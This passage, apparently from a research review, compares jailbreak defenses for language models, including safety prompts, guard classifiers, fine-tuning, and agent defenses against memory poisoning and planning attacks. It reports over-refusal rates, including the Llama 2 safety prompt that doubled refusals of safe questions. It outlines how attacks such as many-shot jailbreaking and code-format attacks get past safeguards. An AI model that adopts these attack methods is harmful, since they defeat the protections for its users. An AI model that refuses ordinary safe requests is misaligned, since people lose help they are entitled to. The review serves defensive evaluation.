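Small differences in time mean little here, since Circuit Breakers shows a delay of 0.21 seconds even though it does no extra work at run time. Self-Reminder appears slower than Llama Guard, but the reminder may have led the model to write longer answers, because reading a few dozen extra tokens should take only a small fraction of a second. The token count is also uncertain, since the study's text gives a figure below 50 per round. Only Aligner is clearly slow, because it writes the answer a second time.

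Xu and colleagues cite the original Llama Guard, but they probably used Llama Guard 2 or 3. The original has 7 billion parameters, while the memory figure of 15,317 megabytes is almost exactly the size of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model stored at two bytes per parameter. A newer version would help to explain why the guard did so much better here than the original Llama Guard did in Wang and colleagues' comparison.

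### Sixteen defenses that need no retraining

*SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and many more defenses, but only defenses that work at run time, so it includes no fine-tuning methods. The researchers ran nine attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, using the first 50 requests in AdvBench. GPT-5-mini judged the answers, and people verified its verdicts. To measure over-refusal, the researchers ran the 250 safe questions in XSTest on both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.5 4B, and counted partial refusals as refusals.

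The 16 defenses include the four hand-written safety prompts described earlier and Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO). Several of the others are filters of one kind or another:

- Self-Eval is a prompted guard that checks the answer before release.
- SafeProbing watches the model for signs of harmful content while it writes.
- Erase-and-Check deletes parts of the request and tests what remains.
- JBShield looks for jailbreaks in the model's hidden states.

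Paraphrase rewords the request before the model sees it.

| Defense | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B | Over-refusal, Llama 3.1 8B | Over-refusal, Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 8.0% | 2.4% |
| Self-Reminder | 6.4% | 22.0% | 4.8% |
| Goal prioritization | 6.2% | 17.6% | 7.2% |
| Intention analysis | 4.2% | 32.4% | 23.2% |
| In-context defense | 20.2% | 7.2% | 7.6% |
| RPO | 10.0% | 57.2% | 16.0% |
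| Self-Eval | 17.8% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| SafeProbing | 5.1% | 6.4% | 7.6% |
| Erase-and-Check | 21.1% | 46.8% | 2.8% |
| SmoothLLM | 20.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| JBShield | 3.6% | 87.6% | 39.6% |
| Aligner | 4.2% | 16.4% | 6.8% |
| Paraphrase | 0.7% | 33.2% | 18.8% |
| Prompt Guard | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Self-Reminder stopped 81% of the attacks that succeeded without it. Goal prioritization stopped about as many, intention analysis stopped a few more, and in-context defense stopped only 41%. Xu and colleagues found a similar rate for Self-Reminder, 91%, on the previous version of the same model, so in both studies a short reminder stopped most of these attacks on an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

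Self-Reminder also made Llama refuse many more safe questions. Without a defense, the model refused 20 of the 250 in whole or in part, and with Self-Reminder it refused 55. On Qwen, the newer model, the number rose only from 6 to 12. Mia and colleagues ran the nine attacks only on Llama, so it is unknown how much Self-Reminder protects Qwen.

On Llama, SafeProbing allowed fewer successful attacks than Self-Reminder and refused fewer safe questions, but it needs access to the model's internals. Among the defenses that need only the input and output text, no filter in the table both matched Self-Reminder's protection and had a clearly lower over-refusal rate. Aligner comes closest, with fewer successful attacks and an over-refusal rate of 16.4%, but it rewrites answers and made many of them less useful.

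No jailbreaks succeeded against Prompt Guard, because it blocked everything, including all 250 safe questions in XSTest. Mia and colleagues may have set it up in a way that flags nearly any input, since the same guard blocked only about 2% of a different set of harmless but dangerous-looking prompts in Wang and colleagues' comparison. A defense called Robust Aligned also refused every safe question, yet 6.7% of the jailbreaks succeeded against it.

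As in the other study, the average obscures large differences between attacks. AutoDAN succeeded 76% of the time without a defense, 66% against in-context defense, 64% against RPO, 20% against Self-Reminder and 10% against goal prioritization. GCG never succeeded against the undefended model, and an attack that uses examples of harmful answers succeeded only once, so these two attacks lower every average without testing any defense. Across the other seven attacks, the average success rate is 43% without a defense and 8% with Self-Reminder.

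The test used 50 requests per attack, so each success changes an attack's success rate by two percentage points. Self-Reminder let through 29 of 450 attempts and goal prioritization let through 28, a difference too small to show which is better. Both stopped clearly more than in-context defense, which let through 91.

Mia and colleagues also rank the defenses by a combined score for security, usefulness and efficiency, and the undefended model comes second or third. They suggest this means additional defenses may bring only small gains on modern models. But the security score comes from XSTest's plainly worded harmful questions. The undefended models already answered only 2.5% to 3.7% of those harmfully, which left a jailbreak defense almost nothing to improve. The same undefended Llama model failed a third of the time against actual jailbreaks.

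### A safe answer from a compromised agent

The same study tested four of the defenses on an agent, a system in which a language model plans a task, calls tools and stores information. The researchers used harmful tasks from the AgentHarm benchmark and three attacks. AgenticRed evolves jailbreak prompts automatically, TRACE targets the agent's planning by breaking a task into parts, and MINJA plants harmful content in the agent's memory. Without an attack, the agent gave harmful final answers to 13.5% of the tasks, and 26% of its plans were unsafe.

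| Defense | Harmful answers: AgenticRed | Harmful answers: TRACE | Harmful answers: MINJA | Unsafe plans: TRACE | Unsafe memory: MINJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 11.5% | 17.3% | 91.5% | 93.2% |
| Self-Reminder | 19.2% | 11.5% | 5.8% | 89.4% | 93.6% |
| In-context defense | 19.2% | 15.4% | 13.5% | 93.3% | 91.3% |
| Erase-and-Check | 7.7% | 1.9% | 5.8% | 89.6% | 91.1% |
| Self-Eval | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 93.6% | 95.7% |

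TRACE raised the share of unsafe plans from 26% to 91%, and none of the four defenses changed that share much. By the usual measure it looks like a failed attack, because it produced slightly fewer harmful final answers than no attack at all. In every condition tested, the agent also retrieved the content that MINJA had planted.

Self-Eval stopped every harmful final answer, which might be enough for an agent that only talks to a user. But withholding the last reply can't undo a message the agent has already sent or a file it has already changed, and harmful content left in its memory can affect a later task. Self-Eval was also slow, taking 503 seconds per task under TRACE, compared with 122 for the undefended agent.

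The safety prompt, Self-Reminder, gave less protection here than in the chat test. It lowered the rate of harmful answers under AgenticRed by about six percentage points and did not lower it under TRACE. The percentages are consistent with a test of 52 tasks, so even its best result, against MINJA, would be a drop from nine harmful answers to three. The input filter Erase-and-Check gave more protection than the prompt against AgenticRed and TRACE, whereas the prompt gave more protection in the chat test.

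### Prompts and guards on a 72-billion-parameter model

Both comparisons used small models. The largest model in these tests is Qwen 2.5 72B, which Yin and colleagues used in their paper on DoubtProbe, their own defense. DoubtProbe is a prompted guard with two branches. One turns the request into a structured outline, reconstructs the request from the outline alone, and checks whether anything important was lost. The other judges the original request directly. The system blocks the request if either branch flags it.

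To show what DoubtProbe adds, Yin and colleagues compared it with several safety prompts and three versions of Llama Guard. They used nine sets of attacks and two sets of harmless requests, one made to look suspicious. The table gives percentages, and its averages weight each set equally. DAN is a set of hand-written role plays, "random search" is an optimized attack, and the second row for Self-Reminder uses its developers' revised wording.

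| Defense | Average attack success | DAN | PAIR | Random search | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7 | 42.8 | 45.1 | 83.0 | 0.1 |
| Self-Reminder | 11.4 | 40.0 | 24.4 | 21.0 | 2.8 |
| Self-Reminder, revised | 9.7 | 38.2 | 20.7 | 12.0 | 1.1 |
| In-context defense | 20.1 | 42.1 | 48.8 | 60.0 | 0.5 |
| Goal prioritization | 6.0 | 32.6 | 3.7 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 2.6 | 13.9 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 59.1 |
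| Llama Guard 3 | 8.0 | 7.4 | 8.5 | 36.0 | 80.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.8 | 32.8 | 22.0 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| DoubtProbe | 3.3 | 24.9 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 1.9 |

The false alarm rates that Yin and colleagues report for Llama Guard 2 and 3 are hard to believe. The guards blocked 71% and 83% of ordinary instructions from a general test of helpfulness, which would make them unusable for any company. Llama Guard 2 raised far fewer false alarms in the JailbreakBench comparison of judges. Similarly, SmoothLLM refused 96% of harmless requests in Yin and colleagues' test but 10% in Mia and colleagues' test. Yin and colleagues most likely set up some of the competing defenses incorrectly, which would make the low attack success rate against Llama Guard 2 meaningless.

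Llama Guard 4 is therefore the guard to compare with the prompts. Goal prioritization let through 6.0% of attacks, compared with 8.8% for Llama Guard 4, and refused almost the same share of harmless requests. The revised Self-Reminder let through about one percentage point more attacks than the guard but refused far fewer harmless requests. On this evidence, a good prompt on a large, reasonably well-trained model can match a modern guard at stopping prewritten attacks.

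Random search heavily influences that result. It succeeded so often against the undefended model that it accounts for almost two fifths of the undefended average, and every defense except in-context defense and Llama Guard 3 cut its success sharply. Prompts did much worse against the DAN set. Self-Reminder lowered the DAN attacks' success rate only from 42.8% to 40.0%, although Xie and colleagues designed the reminder with this kind of role play in mind. Llama Guard 4 and goal prioritization did better, but about a third of these attacks still succeeded.

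An average success rate can hide a serious gap, as it does for CodeAttack, a set of attacks that turns requests into programming tasks in several formats. CodeAttack succeeded 15% of the time overall against the undefended model, but one format succeeded 97% of the time. Goal prioritization reduced that format's success rate only to 56%, while Llama Guard 2 reduced it to 6%, though the reservation about its false alarms still applies.

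DoubtProbe's lead deserves some suspicion because Yin and colleagues were testing their own method. They also chose the tests and set up the competing defenses, some of them apparently badly. Their comparison among those competitors is more credible, since they had no stake in whether a prompt beat a guard. They also measured delay, which rose by 16% to 22% with the safety prompts and by 33% to 50% with the Llama Guard models. However, that measurement used only ten prompts, and the guards ran on an outside service while the safety prompts ran on the researchers' own server.

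### How far the results carry over

Results from different tests can disagree even before anyone adds a defense. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *TERM*) and Mia and colleagues both attacked Llama 3.1 8B. In one study, GCG succeeded 40% of the time and a cipher attack succeeded every time. In the other, GCG never succeeded and the cipher attack succeeded 40% of the time. On Llama 3 8B, Xu and colleagues report a 47% success rate for a multilingual attack, while Wang and colleagues report 4.4%. Xu and colleagues also give two different success rates for PAIR against undefended Mistral, 79.5% in one table and 96% in another.

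These studies used the same attack names but different requests, settings and judges. In *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that an attack success rate therefore describes the whole combination of model, attack, defense, sample of requests and judge. They tested 11 models, 20 attacks and nine defenses on 100 harmful requests, and tracked each request through the system with and without a defense.

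In side-by-side tests, a low attack success rate sometimes meant that the model couldn't carry out a garbled request, so a defense that appears to stop an attack may only have confused the model. Some defenses also backfired, causing the model to give a harmful answer to a request it had previously answered safely. A good average can hide these cases. The same judge could also reach a different verdict on an identical answer when the researchers changed the description of the forbidden behavior.

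Model size is another obstacle, but its effect differed between tests. Dang and colleagues ran seven attacks on undefended Qwen 3 models of different sizes. The share of attacks that failed rose from 53% for the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to 80% for the largest, with 32 billion, after a dip at 1.7 billion. In Xu and colleagues' test, however, the 13 attacks succeeded 62% of the time on average against both Qwen 3 with 235 billion parameters and the much smaller Mistral 7B. They succeeded 17% of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini and 23% against Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

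Models of nearly the same size can also differ in how vulnerable they are. In Yin and colleagues' test, the average attack success rate without a defense was 24% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 39% for Llama 3.1 70B. The difference was largest on CodeAttack, which succeeded 15% of the time against Qwen and 65% against Llama. Since Self-Reminder's benefit varied so much between Mistral and Llama 3, a result for one large model may not hold for another.

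Xu and colleagues did not test any of their five defenses on the stronger models, so their work doesn't show how much a reminder or a guard would help those models. Current models are stronger still. When a model already refuses most attacks, a test with 50 or 200 requests produces too few successful attacks to compare defenses, as with Llama 3, where 22 attacks succeeded.

The attacks were also mostly fixed before testing. Yin and colleagues say this of their main comparison, which replayed prompts from published collections. Xu and colleagues are less clear. They describe creating a harmful prompt and then presenting it to the model with or without a defense, but their diagram shows an attacker refining the prompt against the defended system. Yin and colleagues also ran three adaptive attacks, but only against DoubtProbe, not against the safety prompts or Llama Guard.

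## Can instructions replace training?

Xu and colleagues' side-by-side test added Self-Reminder to whatever safety training a model already had, so it doesn't show what a prompt could do in place of that training. To find out, researchers need to compare a model that has little safety training but is given a safety prompt with a safety-trained model. The same question comes up for guards, because a developer can either train a guard on labeled examples or tell a general language model what to look for.

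### A safety prompt on a barely trained assistant

An experiment for CS 2881r, a Harvard course on AI alignment, came close to this comparison. It used two reasoning models with 8 billion parameters, trained to imitate the larger DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B had little training specifically for safety, while RealSafe-R1-8B had additional safety training inspired by deliberative alignment, which teaches a model written rules through a form of context distillation.

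The experiment used three safety prompts: a few sentences asking the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, a list of eight principles, and 30 lines of detailed rules. It tested each model with no safety prompt, with each one alone, and with every combination of them, which made eight settings. Each run had 500 test prompts, made up of 200 toxic requests from OR-Bench, 200 harmless OR-Bench requests that look dangerous (50 of them from the hard subset), and 100 difficult general questions. Each setting had three runs with fresh samples.

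With a suitable prompt, the DeepSeek model came within 5% of RealSafe's refusal rate on toxic requests. It refused about half as many harmless requests as RealSafe did in the hard subset, and between a tenth and a fifth as many of the other harmless ones. The shortest prompt tended to cause the most over-refusal, perhaps because it gave the model little guidance on which requests to refuse.

Prompting did better than training in this comparison, but RealSafe is a weak baseline. It refused 98% to 100% of the harmless requests in the hard subset, so its training had taught it to refuse almost anything that looked dangerous. The two models also had different base models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, which could explain part of the gap. The over-refusal rates varied a lot between runs, and each run included only 50 requests from the hard subset.

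The experiment also included no jailbreaks. Its toxic requests were plainly worded, and Zheng and colleagues had already found that a safety prompt makes models more likely to refuse such requests. The result suggests that a prompt can produce much of the tendency to refuse that safety training would otherwise produce, but it doesn't show whether the model would still refuse when attacked with a jailbreak.

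Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) give some evidence on that in *SelfDefend*, where they ran ten attacks on several models with and without in-context defense, the safety prompt made of sample refusals. The table shows unweighted averages over the ten attacks.

| Model | Attack success, no defense | With sample refusals | Successes stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 31.5% | 17.8% | 43% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.5% | 45.8% | 30% |
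| Llama 2 7B | 57.5% | 46.7% | 19% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.0% | 69.8% | 0% |

On Mistral, the model with the least safety training, the sample refusals gave no protection on average. One attack, LLM-Fuzzer, succeeded far more often with the defense than without it, but even excluding that attack, the defense lowered the average attack success rate only from 73% to 69%. The defense also lowered the share of ordinary instructions that Mistral answered, from 97% to 93%.

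Safety training can't fully explain how the models rank, since Llama 2 had a lot of it and still gained less than GPT-3.5. General ability probably matters too. The success rates for nine of the ten attacks are inflated because the researchers detected refusals by string matching.

A model without safety training can still refuse. Qi and colleagues found that a version of Llama 2 without this training rarely gave a harmful answer once they had written the start of a refusal for it. A safety prompt, however, has to get the model to start the refusal by itself. When Mistral was under attack, a sample refusal elsewhere in the input was usually not enough to do that.

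### When the training has a gap

A safety prompt could still help where a model's safety training is generally good but misses a particular kind of attack, though it helped only slightly in a recent test on diffusion language models, which write by filling in blanks. Gan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates*, attacked such models by giving them partly blanked answers to complete. On HarmBench, the attack succeeded about 76% of the time against the three models they also tested with Self-Reminder, and 69.5% to 72% of the time with the reminder added.

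On JailbreakBench, the attack succeeded more often with the reminder than without it on all three models, and on a third set of harmful requests the reminder did not reduce the attack's success. One of the models, Dream, could refuse harmful requests, since it had given no harmful answers to HarmBench's plain requests. Gan and colleagues think the reminder fails because the model receives a text to complete as well as a harmful request, and the visible words in that text keep guiding it toward the harmful content.

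An older case seemed to favor prompts. In 2024, when models had begun to accept very long inputs, researchers described many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the input with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. The model learns to follow the pattern through in-context learning. With 205 examples, the attack succeeded 61% of the time on one category of requests to Anthropic's Claude 2.0. Adding 20 sample refusals to the input lowered the success rate only to 54%, but a written warning before and after the user's text lowered it to 2%.

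Wei and colleagues' theory would predict the weak result for sample refusals. If every example counts as evidence for one kind of behavior, 205 harmful answers outweigh 20 refusals. The warning, which closely resembles Self-Reminder, is an instruction, so it doesn't have to outnumber the harmful answers.

The same researchers found that fine-tuning helped less than they had hoped. They measured the average negative log-probability of a harmful answer, which falls as that answer becomes more likely, and found that it follows a power law in the number of examples *n*:

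−E[log P(harmful answer | *n* examples)] = *C* × *n*^(−α) + *K*.

Fine-tuning raised *C*, which made the attack less likely to work with the same number of examples. But it left the exponent α almost unchanged, so adding examples still helped the attacker as much as before. Suppose that *K* is zero, α is 0.1 and training raises *C* by 20%. The attacker needs about six times as many examples (1.2¹⁰) to get back to the same probability. That is a real obstacle only if the model limits inputs to a short length. The result was the same for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, even when the training data included many-shot attacks with harmless answers.

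This wasn't a fair comparison between a prompt and training, because Claude 2.0 had already been through safety training when the researchers added the warning. The 2% attack success rate therefore reflects both. The researchers also measured the prompts by attack success but the fine-tuning mainly by log-probability. They left the warning's effect on harmless requests for later work.

Later fine-tuning has also worked better. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 texts, including ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks that end with a proper answer. This time, extra examples helped the attacker substantially less, and on some test sets they didn't help at all. With 48 examples in the input, the original model was highly vulnerable, while the fine-tuned one almost never gave an inappropriate answer. It also refused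 fewer harmless requests from OR-Bench's hard subset than the original did.

The results may differ partly because the two studies trained on attacks of different lengths. The 2024 researchers trained on attacks with up to ten examples and tested with up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with up to 49 or 65 examples, depending on the type, and tested with no more than 48, so their tests never exceeded the lengths the model had seen. They project that on one of their test sets the fine-tuned model would start to fail at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They consider this too long for the model because they give its input limit as 8,192 tokens, but Llama 3.1 accepts 128,000. Their training may therefore have only raised the number of examples an attack needs.

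### A prompted guard against a trained one

Instructions have a better record of replacing training in guards. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) provides the cleanest comparison because two of its guards started from the same model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. One guard, ShieldGemma, is that model after further training to classify harmful content. For the other, the researchers wrote a prompt with instructions and a few examples and did no training of their own.

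McKenzie and colleagues also tested WildGuard, Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4 and a prompted version of Qwen3. They placed each guard on both the inputs and the outputs of Qwen3-14B and adjusted its threshold so that the whole system refused 15% of harmless requests. They then ran three attacks, including the persuasion attack PAP. Each attack made many attempts at each request and counted as successful if any attempt worked.

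The prompted Gemma 2 did best in every comparison, and ShieldGemma was the best of the trained guards against PAP. On ClearHarm, a set of requests for severely harmful information with no innocent use, the prompted Gemma 2 cut the attack success rate to 0%. A further attack, designed to defeat the parts of the system one at a time, succeeded on 71% of the ClearHarm requests.

Several features of the test favored the defender or the prompted guards. A refusal rate of 15% is too high for most products, as the researchers acknowledge, and they counted only the most harmful answers as successful attacks. Some trained guards are designed to read the user's message along with the answer, but the output filters received only the answer. ClearHarm also has no borderline cases. On a more general set of requests, PAP did better against the prompted guards, probably because many of those requests could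 have a legitimate purpose and the answers to them look responsible.

Still, the test shows that specialized training doesn't necessarily make a model a better guard. ShieldGemma was trained to apply particular definitions of harm to ordinary content, which may have made it less able to adapt to disguised requests.

*SelfDefend* compares prompted and trained guards of very different sizes. Wang, Wu and colleagues used GPT-4 as a guard with two instructions. The direct instruction is to point out any part of the request that violates its safety policies, and the intention-first instruction is to summarize the request's true intention before judging it. They also had GPT-4 apply each instruction to 38,961 prompts and trained Llama 2 7B on its answers. The table shows how many attacks on GPT-4 each guard let through, again averaged over the ten attacks.

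| Guard | How it learned the task | Attacks let through |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, direct | Instruction only | 7.1% |
| GPT-4, intention first | Instruction and two examples | 14.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, intention first | Trained on GPT-4's answers | 18.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, direct | Trained on GPT-4's answers | 23.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Trained | 26.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Trained | 40.1% |
| Llama Guard | Trained | 66.0% |

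The prompted guards did best, but GPT-4 is much larger than the trained guards, which all have 7 or 8 billion parameters. The two small guards trained on GPT-4's answers suggest that the methods can be combined by writing instructions for a large model and training a small one to copy its verdicts. These small guards did well in English but poorly in other languages, and all of their training prompts were in English. They let through 57% and 72% of the requests in Bengali, compared with 30% and 14% for GPT-4.

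### General models and guards on the market

In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) compared five specialized guards that companies sell or publish with six general models given a simple prompt asking whether a request was harmful. Their benchmark, BELLS, has 990 plain prompts, from harmless to harmful, and more than 5,000 rewritten as jailbreaks. The benchmark covers only single user messages, not answers or longer conversations.

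The table gives results for eight of the 11 systems. The headings of the two detection columns appear to be swapped in the paper's main table, because the paper's separate results for plain requests average to the figures in the jailbreak column. The headings are corrected here.

| System | Plain harmful requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
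| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| Mistral Large, prompted | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3, prompted | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| NeMo | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |

All six general models ranked above all five specialized guards on the benchmark's combined score. The best specialized guard, NVIDIA's NeMo, was GPT-3.5 with an elaborate prompt in this test, so general models following instructions took the top seven places.

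The very low scores of LLM Guard and Prompt Guard on plain requests are less serious than they look. Prompt Guard is meant to detect the form of an attack, not plain requests. Its failures on jailbreaks in unfamiliar formats are more serious, because it is meant to detect jailbreaks. Mariaccia and colleagues found that both guards missed simple encodings of a harmful request but caught some sophisticated attacks of a familiar kind.

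Llama Guard 4 is a fairer comparison because its developers trained it to judge content. The researchers tested it only on plain requests, and it caught about 63% of them, averaged over 11 categories of harm, compared with 85% for GPT-4. But it did better than every prompted model in one category, expert advice, catching 47% while they caught between 3% and 30%. The researchers instructed the general models only to judge whether a request was harmful, and the models may not have classified requests for medical or legal advice that way.

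The advantage of general models has since narrowed. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems, including newer general models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The best specialized guards caught 93% to 96% of harmful content, with no significant difference from the best general models and similarly few false alarms. In another version of the study, covering 28 systems, general models still caught more jailbreaks and raised fewer false alarms on them. A trained guard can therefore now do as well as a prompted one on plain harmful content, but general models are still better at detecting disguised requests, and developers can change their instructions quickly.

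### Guards that read a written policy

The poor results on expert advice show the limits of asking a model whether something is "harmful" without defining the word. A developer can fix this by specifying what to block. Llama Guard takes a list of categories in its input, although its training covered a particular set.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, is an open-weight reasoning model trained to judge text against whatever policy the developer supplies. The policy replaces the labeled examples that would normally teach a guard its rules, but the model still learns how to apply a policy through training. OpenAI cautions that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

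Developers train Anthropic's constitutional classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules. Changing the rules therefore requires new examples and retraining, whereas a guard that reads its policy at run time can apply a new version to the next message.

### Why a model catches what it would answer

Safety instructions seem to be more effective in a separate guard than in the assistant. A plausible reason is that an assistant has to be both helpful and safe, and a jailbreak sets these goals against each other, while a guard only has to label the text. Role play that makes a harmful answer seem to fit a scene has less effect on the guard because it isn't writing the scene. The guard's output is also only a word or a short passage, so an attack that makes the assistant begin by agreeing doesn't necessarily change the guard's verdict.

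BELLS provides some support for Zheng and colleagues' finding that models can recognize harm without refusing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the requests that it had itself labeled harmful when asked, and Mistral Large answered more than half.

*SelfDefend* allows a closer check because it used the same model as assistant and as guard. The figures are averages over the same ten attacks. The answering column shows the attack success rate, and the other columns show the share of attacks the model failed to flag.

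| Model | Answering | Detecting, direct instruction | Detecting, intention first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 31.5% | 7.1% | 14.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.5% | 88.3% | 32.3% |

With the direct instruction, GPT-4 did better as a guard than as an assistant against all of the ten attacks except the Bengali requests. GPT-3.5 did no better as a guard against any of the ten with that instruction, and it flagged only 2% of the hand-written jailbreaks. When it had to state the request's intention first, it did better as a guard than as an assistant against eight of the ten. Evidently, a model in a separate guard role must still be able to recognize a disguised harmful request, and a weaker model needs more help from the instruction to do so.

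The gap for GPT-4 is probably smaller than it appears in the table. The assistant ran without a safety prompt, so the comparison reflects the effect of having an instruction as much as the difference between the two roles. Adding sample refusals to the assistant's prompt lowered its average attack success rate from 31.5% to 17.8%, more than half of the distance to 7.1%. String matching also inflated the assistant's attack success rate.

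The guard may also have done well because nobody was attacking it. PAIR, TAP and several other attacks search for prompts that work on the assistant, and the guard only receives the resulting prompts. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 also did better as a guard than as an assistant against attacks that the researchers had not tuned to its answers. As an assistant, it answered 8% of the GCG prompts, which they had optimized against Vicuna, and 4.7% of the hand-written jailbreaks. As a guard, it failed to flag only 1% and 0.4%, respectively. But the staged attack in *STACK* shows how much worse a prompted guard can do once an attacker targets it too.

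For small models, the advantage may reverse. In Mia and colleagues' test on Llama 3.1 8B, attacks succeeded nearly three times as often with the prompted guard Self-Eval as with Self-Reminder, which gives the instruction to the assistant itself. But Self-Eval caused much less over-refusal, so it may have missed more attacks partly because it was less strict, and not only because a small model is a poor judge.

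## What does each defense cost in refused requests, answer quality, time and money?

A stricter defense usually refuses more harmless requests. It can also make the remaining answers worse, slower or more expensive. In *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too*, Mai, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured refusals and answer quality for seven defenses on seven models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4.

### Seven defenses tested for side effects

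The seven defenses are of three kinds. The only prompt detector is a perplexity filter. The prompt modifications are Self-Reminder, in-context defense, SmoothLLM and Prompt Adversarial Tuning (PAT), which searches for a defensive string of tokens much as RPO does. The fine-tuning methods are SafeUnlearn, which trains a model to forget harmful knowledge, and Configurable Safety Tuning (CST), which trains it on artificial preference data. The study includes no guard classifier, so its detection results apply only to perplexity filtering.

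Mai and colleagues gave each model three sets of prompts:

- 570 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to measure answer quality;
- 3,000 jailbreaks made with six attack methods;
- 500 questions that look harmful, such as how to kill a mosquito, to measure over-refusal.

Half of the 500 questions are labeled "controversial" rather than "harmless", so some of the refusals may be defensible. Partial refusals counted as refusals.

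The researchers used fine-tuned models that others had published, which covered only three of the seven models: SafeUnlearn for Mistral 7B and Vicuna, and CST for Llama 3 8B. The table therefore compares each defense with undefended versions of the same models. The percentages are averages of the results for individual models, and the last column is in percentage points.

| Defense | Models | Correct answers | Harmless-looking questions refused | Change in attack success |
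|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 7 | 51% → 51% | 15% → 15% | 0 |
| SmoothLLM | 7 | 51% → 51% | 15% → 24% | −13 |
| Self-Reminder | 7 | 51% → 51% | 15% → 40% | −16 |
| PAT | 7 | 51% → 44% | 15% → 30% | −7 |
| In-context defense | 7 | 51% → 46% | 15% → 38% | −8 |
| SafeUnlearn | 2 | 33% → 50% | 9% → 41% | not given separately |
| CST | 1 | 66% → 62% | 19% → 95% | +1 |

Detection didn't change attack success, prompt modification lowered it by 11 points on average, and fine-tuning lowered it by 27 points. Refusals of harmless-looking questions stayed at 15% with detection and rose from 15% to 33% with prompt modification. With fine-tuning, they rose from 12% to 59% on the three models that had a fine-tuned version.

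Of the prompt modifications, Self-Reminder stopped the most attacks and caused the most over-refusal, but it left accuracy almost unchanged. Xu and colleagues found little or no loss on logic and mathematics with Self-Reminder or Llama Guard. Circuit Breakers caused a small loss, and Aligner caused a larger one because its rewriting can make a correct answer wrong.

Llama 2 did much worse with PAT and in-context defense than the averages across models. Its accuracy fell from 31% to 2% with PAT and to 3% with in-context defense. With in-context defense, it also refused 91% of the harmless-looking questions. Mai and colleagues read the answers and found that Llama 2 was refusing the harmful request in the defense's example, not the user's question. GPT-4 did slightly better on the knowledge test with most of the prompt modifications, perhaps because they led it to write longer reasoning.

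SafeUnlearn's gain in accuracy comes almost entirely from Mistral, which rose from 18% to 50% because the fine-tuned version followed the answer format more often, not because it had learned more facts. The test counted answers in the wrong format as wrong. SafeUnlearn also raised Mistral's refusals of harmless-looking questions from 7% to 42%, compared with 22% under Self-Reminder. CST was not worth using on Llama 3, because it made the model refuse nearly everything that looked harmful, and fewer than 5% of the attacks had succeeded without it.

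Mai and colleagues combine the three results in one score,

USEIndex = [accuracy × (1 − attack success rate) × (1 − false refusal rate)]^(1/3).

SafeUnlearn scored 0.65, SmoothLLM 0.64, no defense 0.63, Self-Reminder 0.61 and CST 0.31. The paper concludes that fine-tuning gives the best balance, but of its two fine-tuning methods, only SafeUnlearn supports this. The ranking also compares scores from different sets of models. By the same formula, undefended Llama 3 would score about 0.8, so CST lowered the score by more than the gap from the no-defense average of 0.63 suggests.

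### How Meta withdrew Llama 2's safety prompt

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 with a default safety prompt. Within weeks, an early version of XSTest measured how often the model refused harmless questions. Röttger and colleagues later tested the 70-billion-parameter version with and without that prompt, and Mistral 7B with and without a safety prompt from its developer. Three of the researchers read and labeled the answers. The table gives percentages of XSTest's 250 safe and 200 unsafe questions.

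| Model | Safe: fully refused | Safe: partly refused | Unsafe: fully refused | Unsafe: partly refused | Unsafe: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, default prompt | 38 | 21.6 | 99.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Llama 2, no prompt | 14 | 15.6 | 97.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B, no prompt | 0.8 | 0.8 | 23.5 | 12.5 | 64 |
| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 9.6 | 9.2 | 87.5 | 9 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4 | 6.4 | 2 | 97.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

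On the XSTest questions, Llama 2's safety prompt doubled the share of safe questions that the model refused in whole or in part, from about 30% to 60%. The benefit was that four partial refusals of unsafe questions became full ones. But XSTest contains no jailbreaks, so the prompt may help more against them than these figures suggest.

Meta removed the prompt in response to the XSTest findings and other criticism. In the notes that accompany Llama 2's code, Meta attributes false refusals to causes such as "overly broad instructions to be cautious". It recommends running the model without a system prompt by default and keeps the old one only as an example for people who want to experiment.

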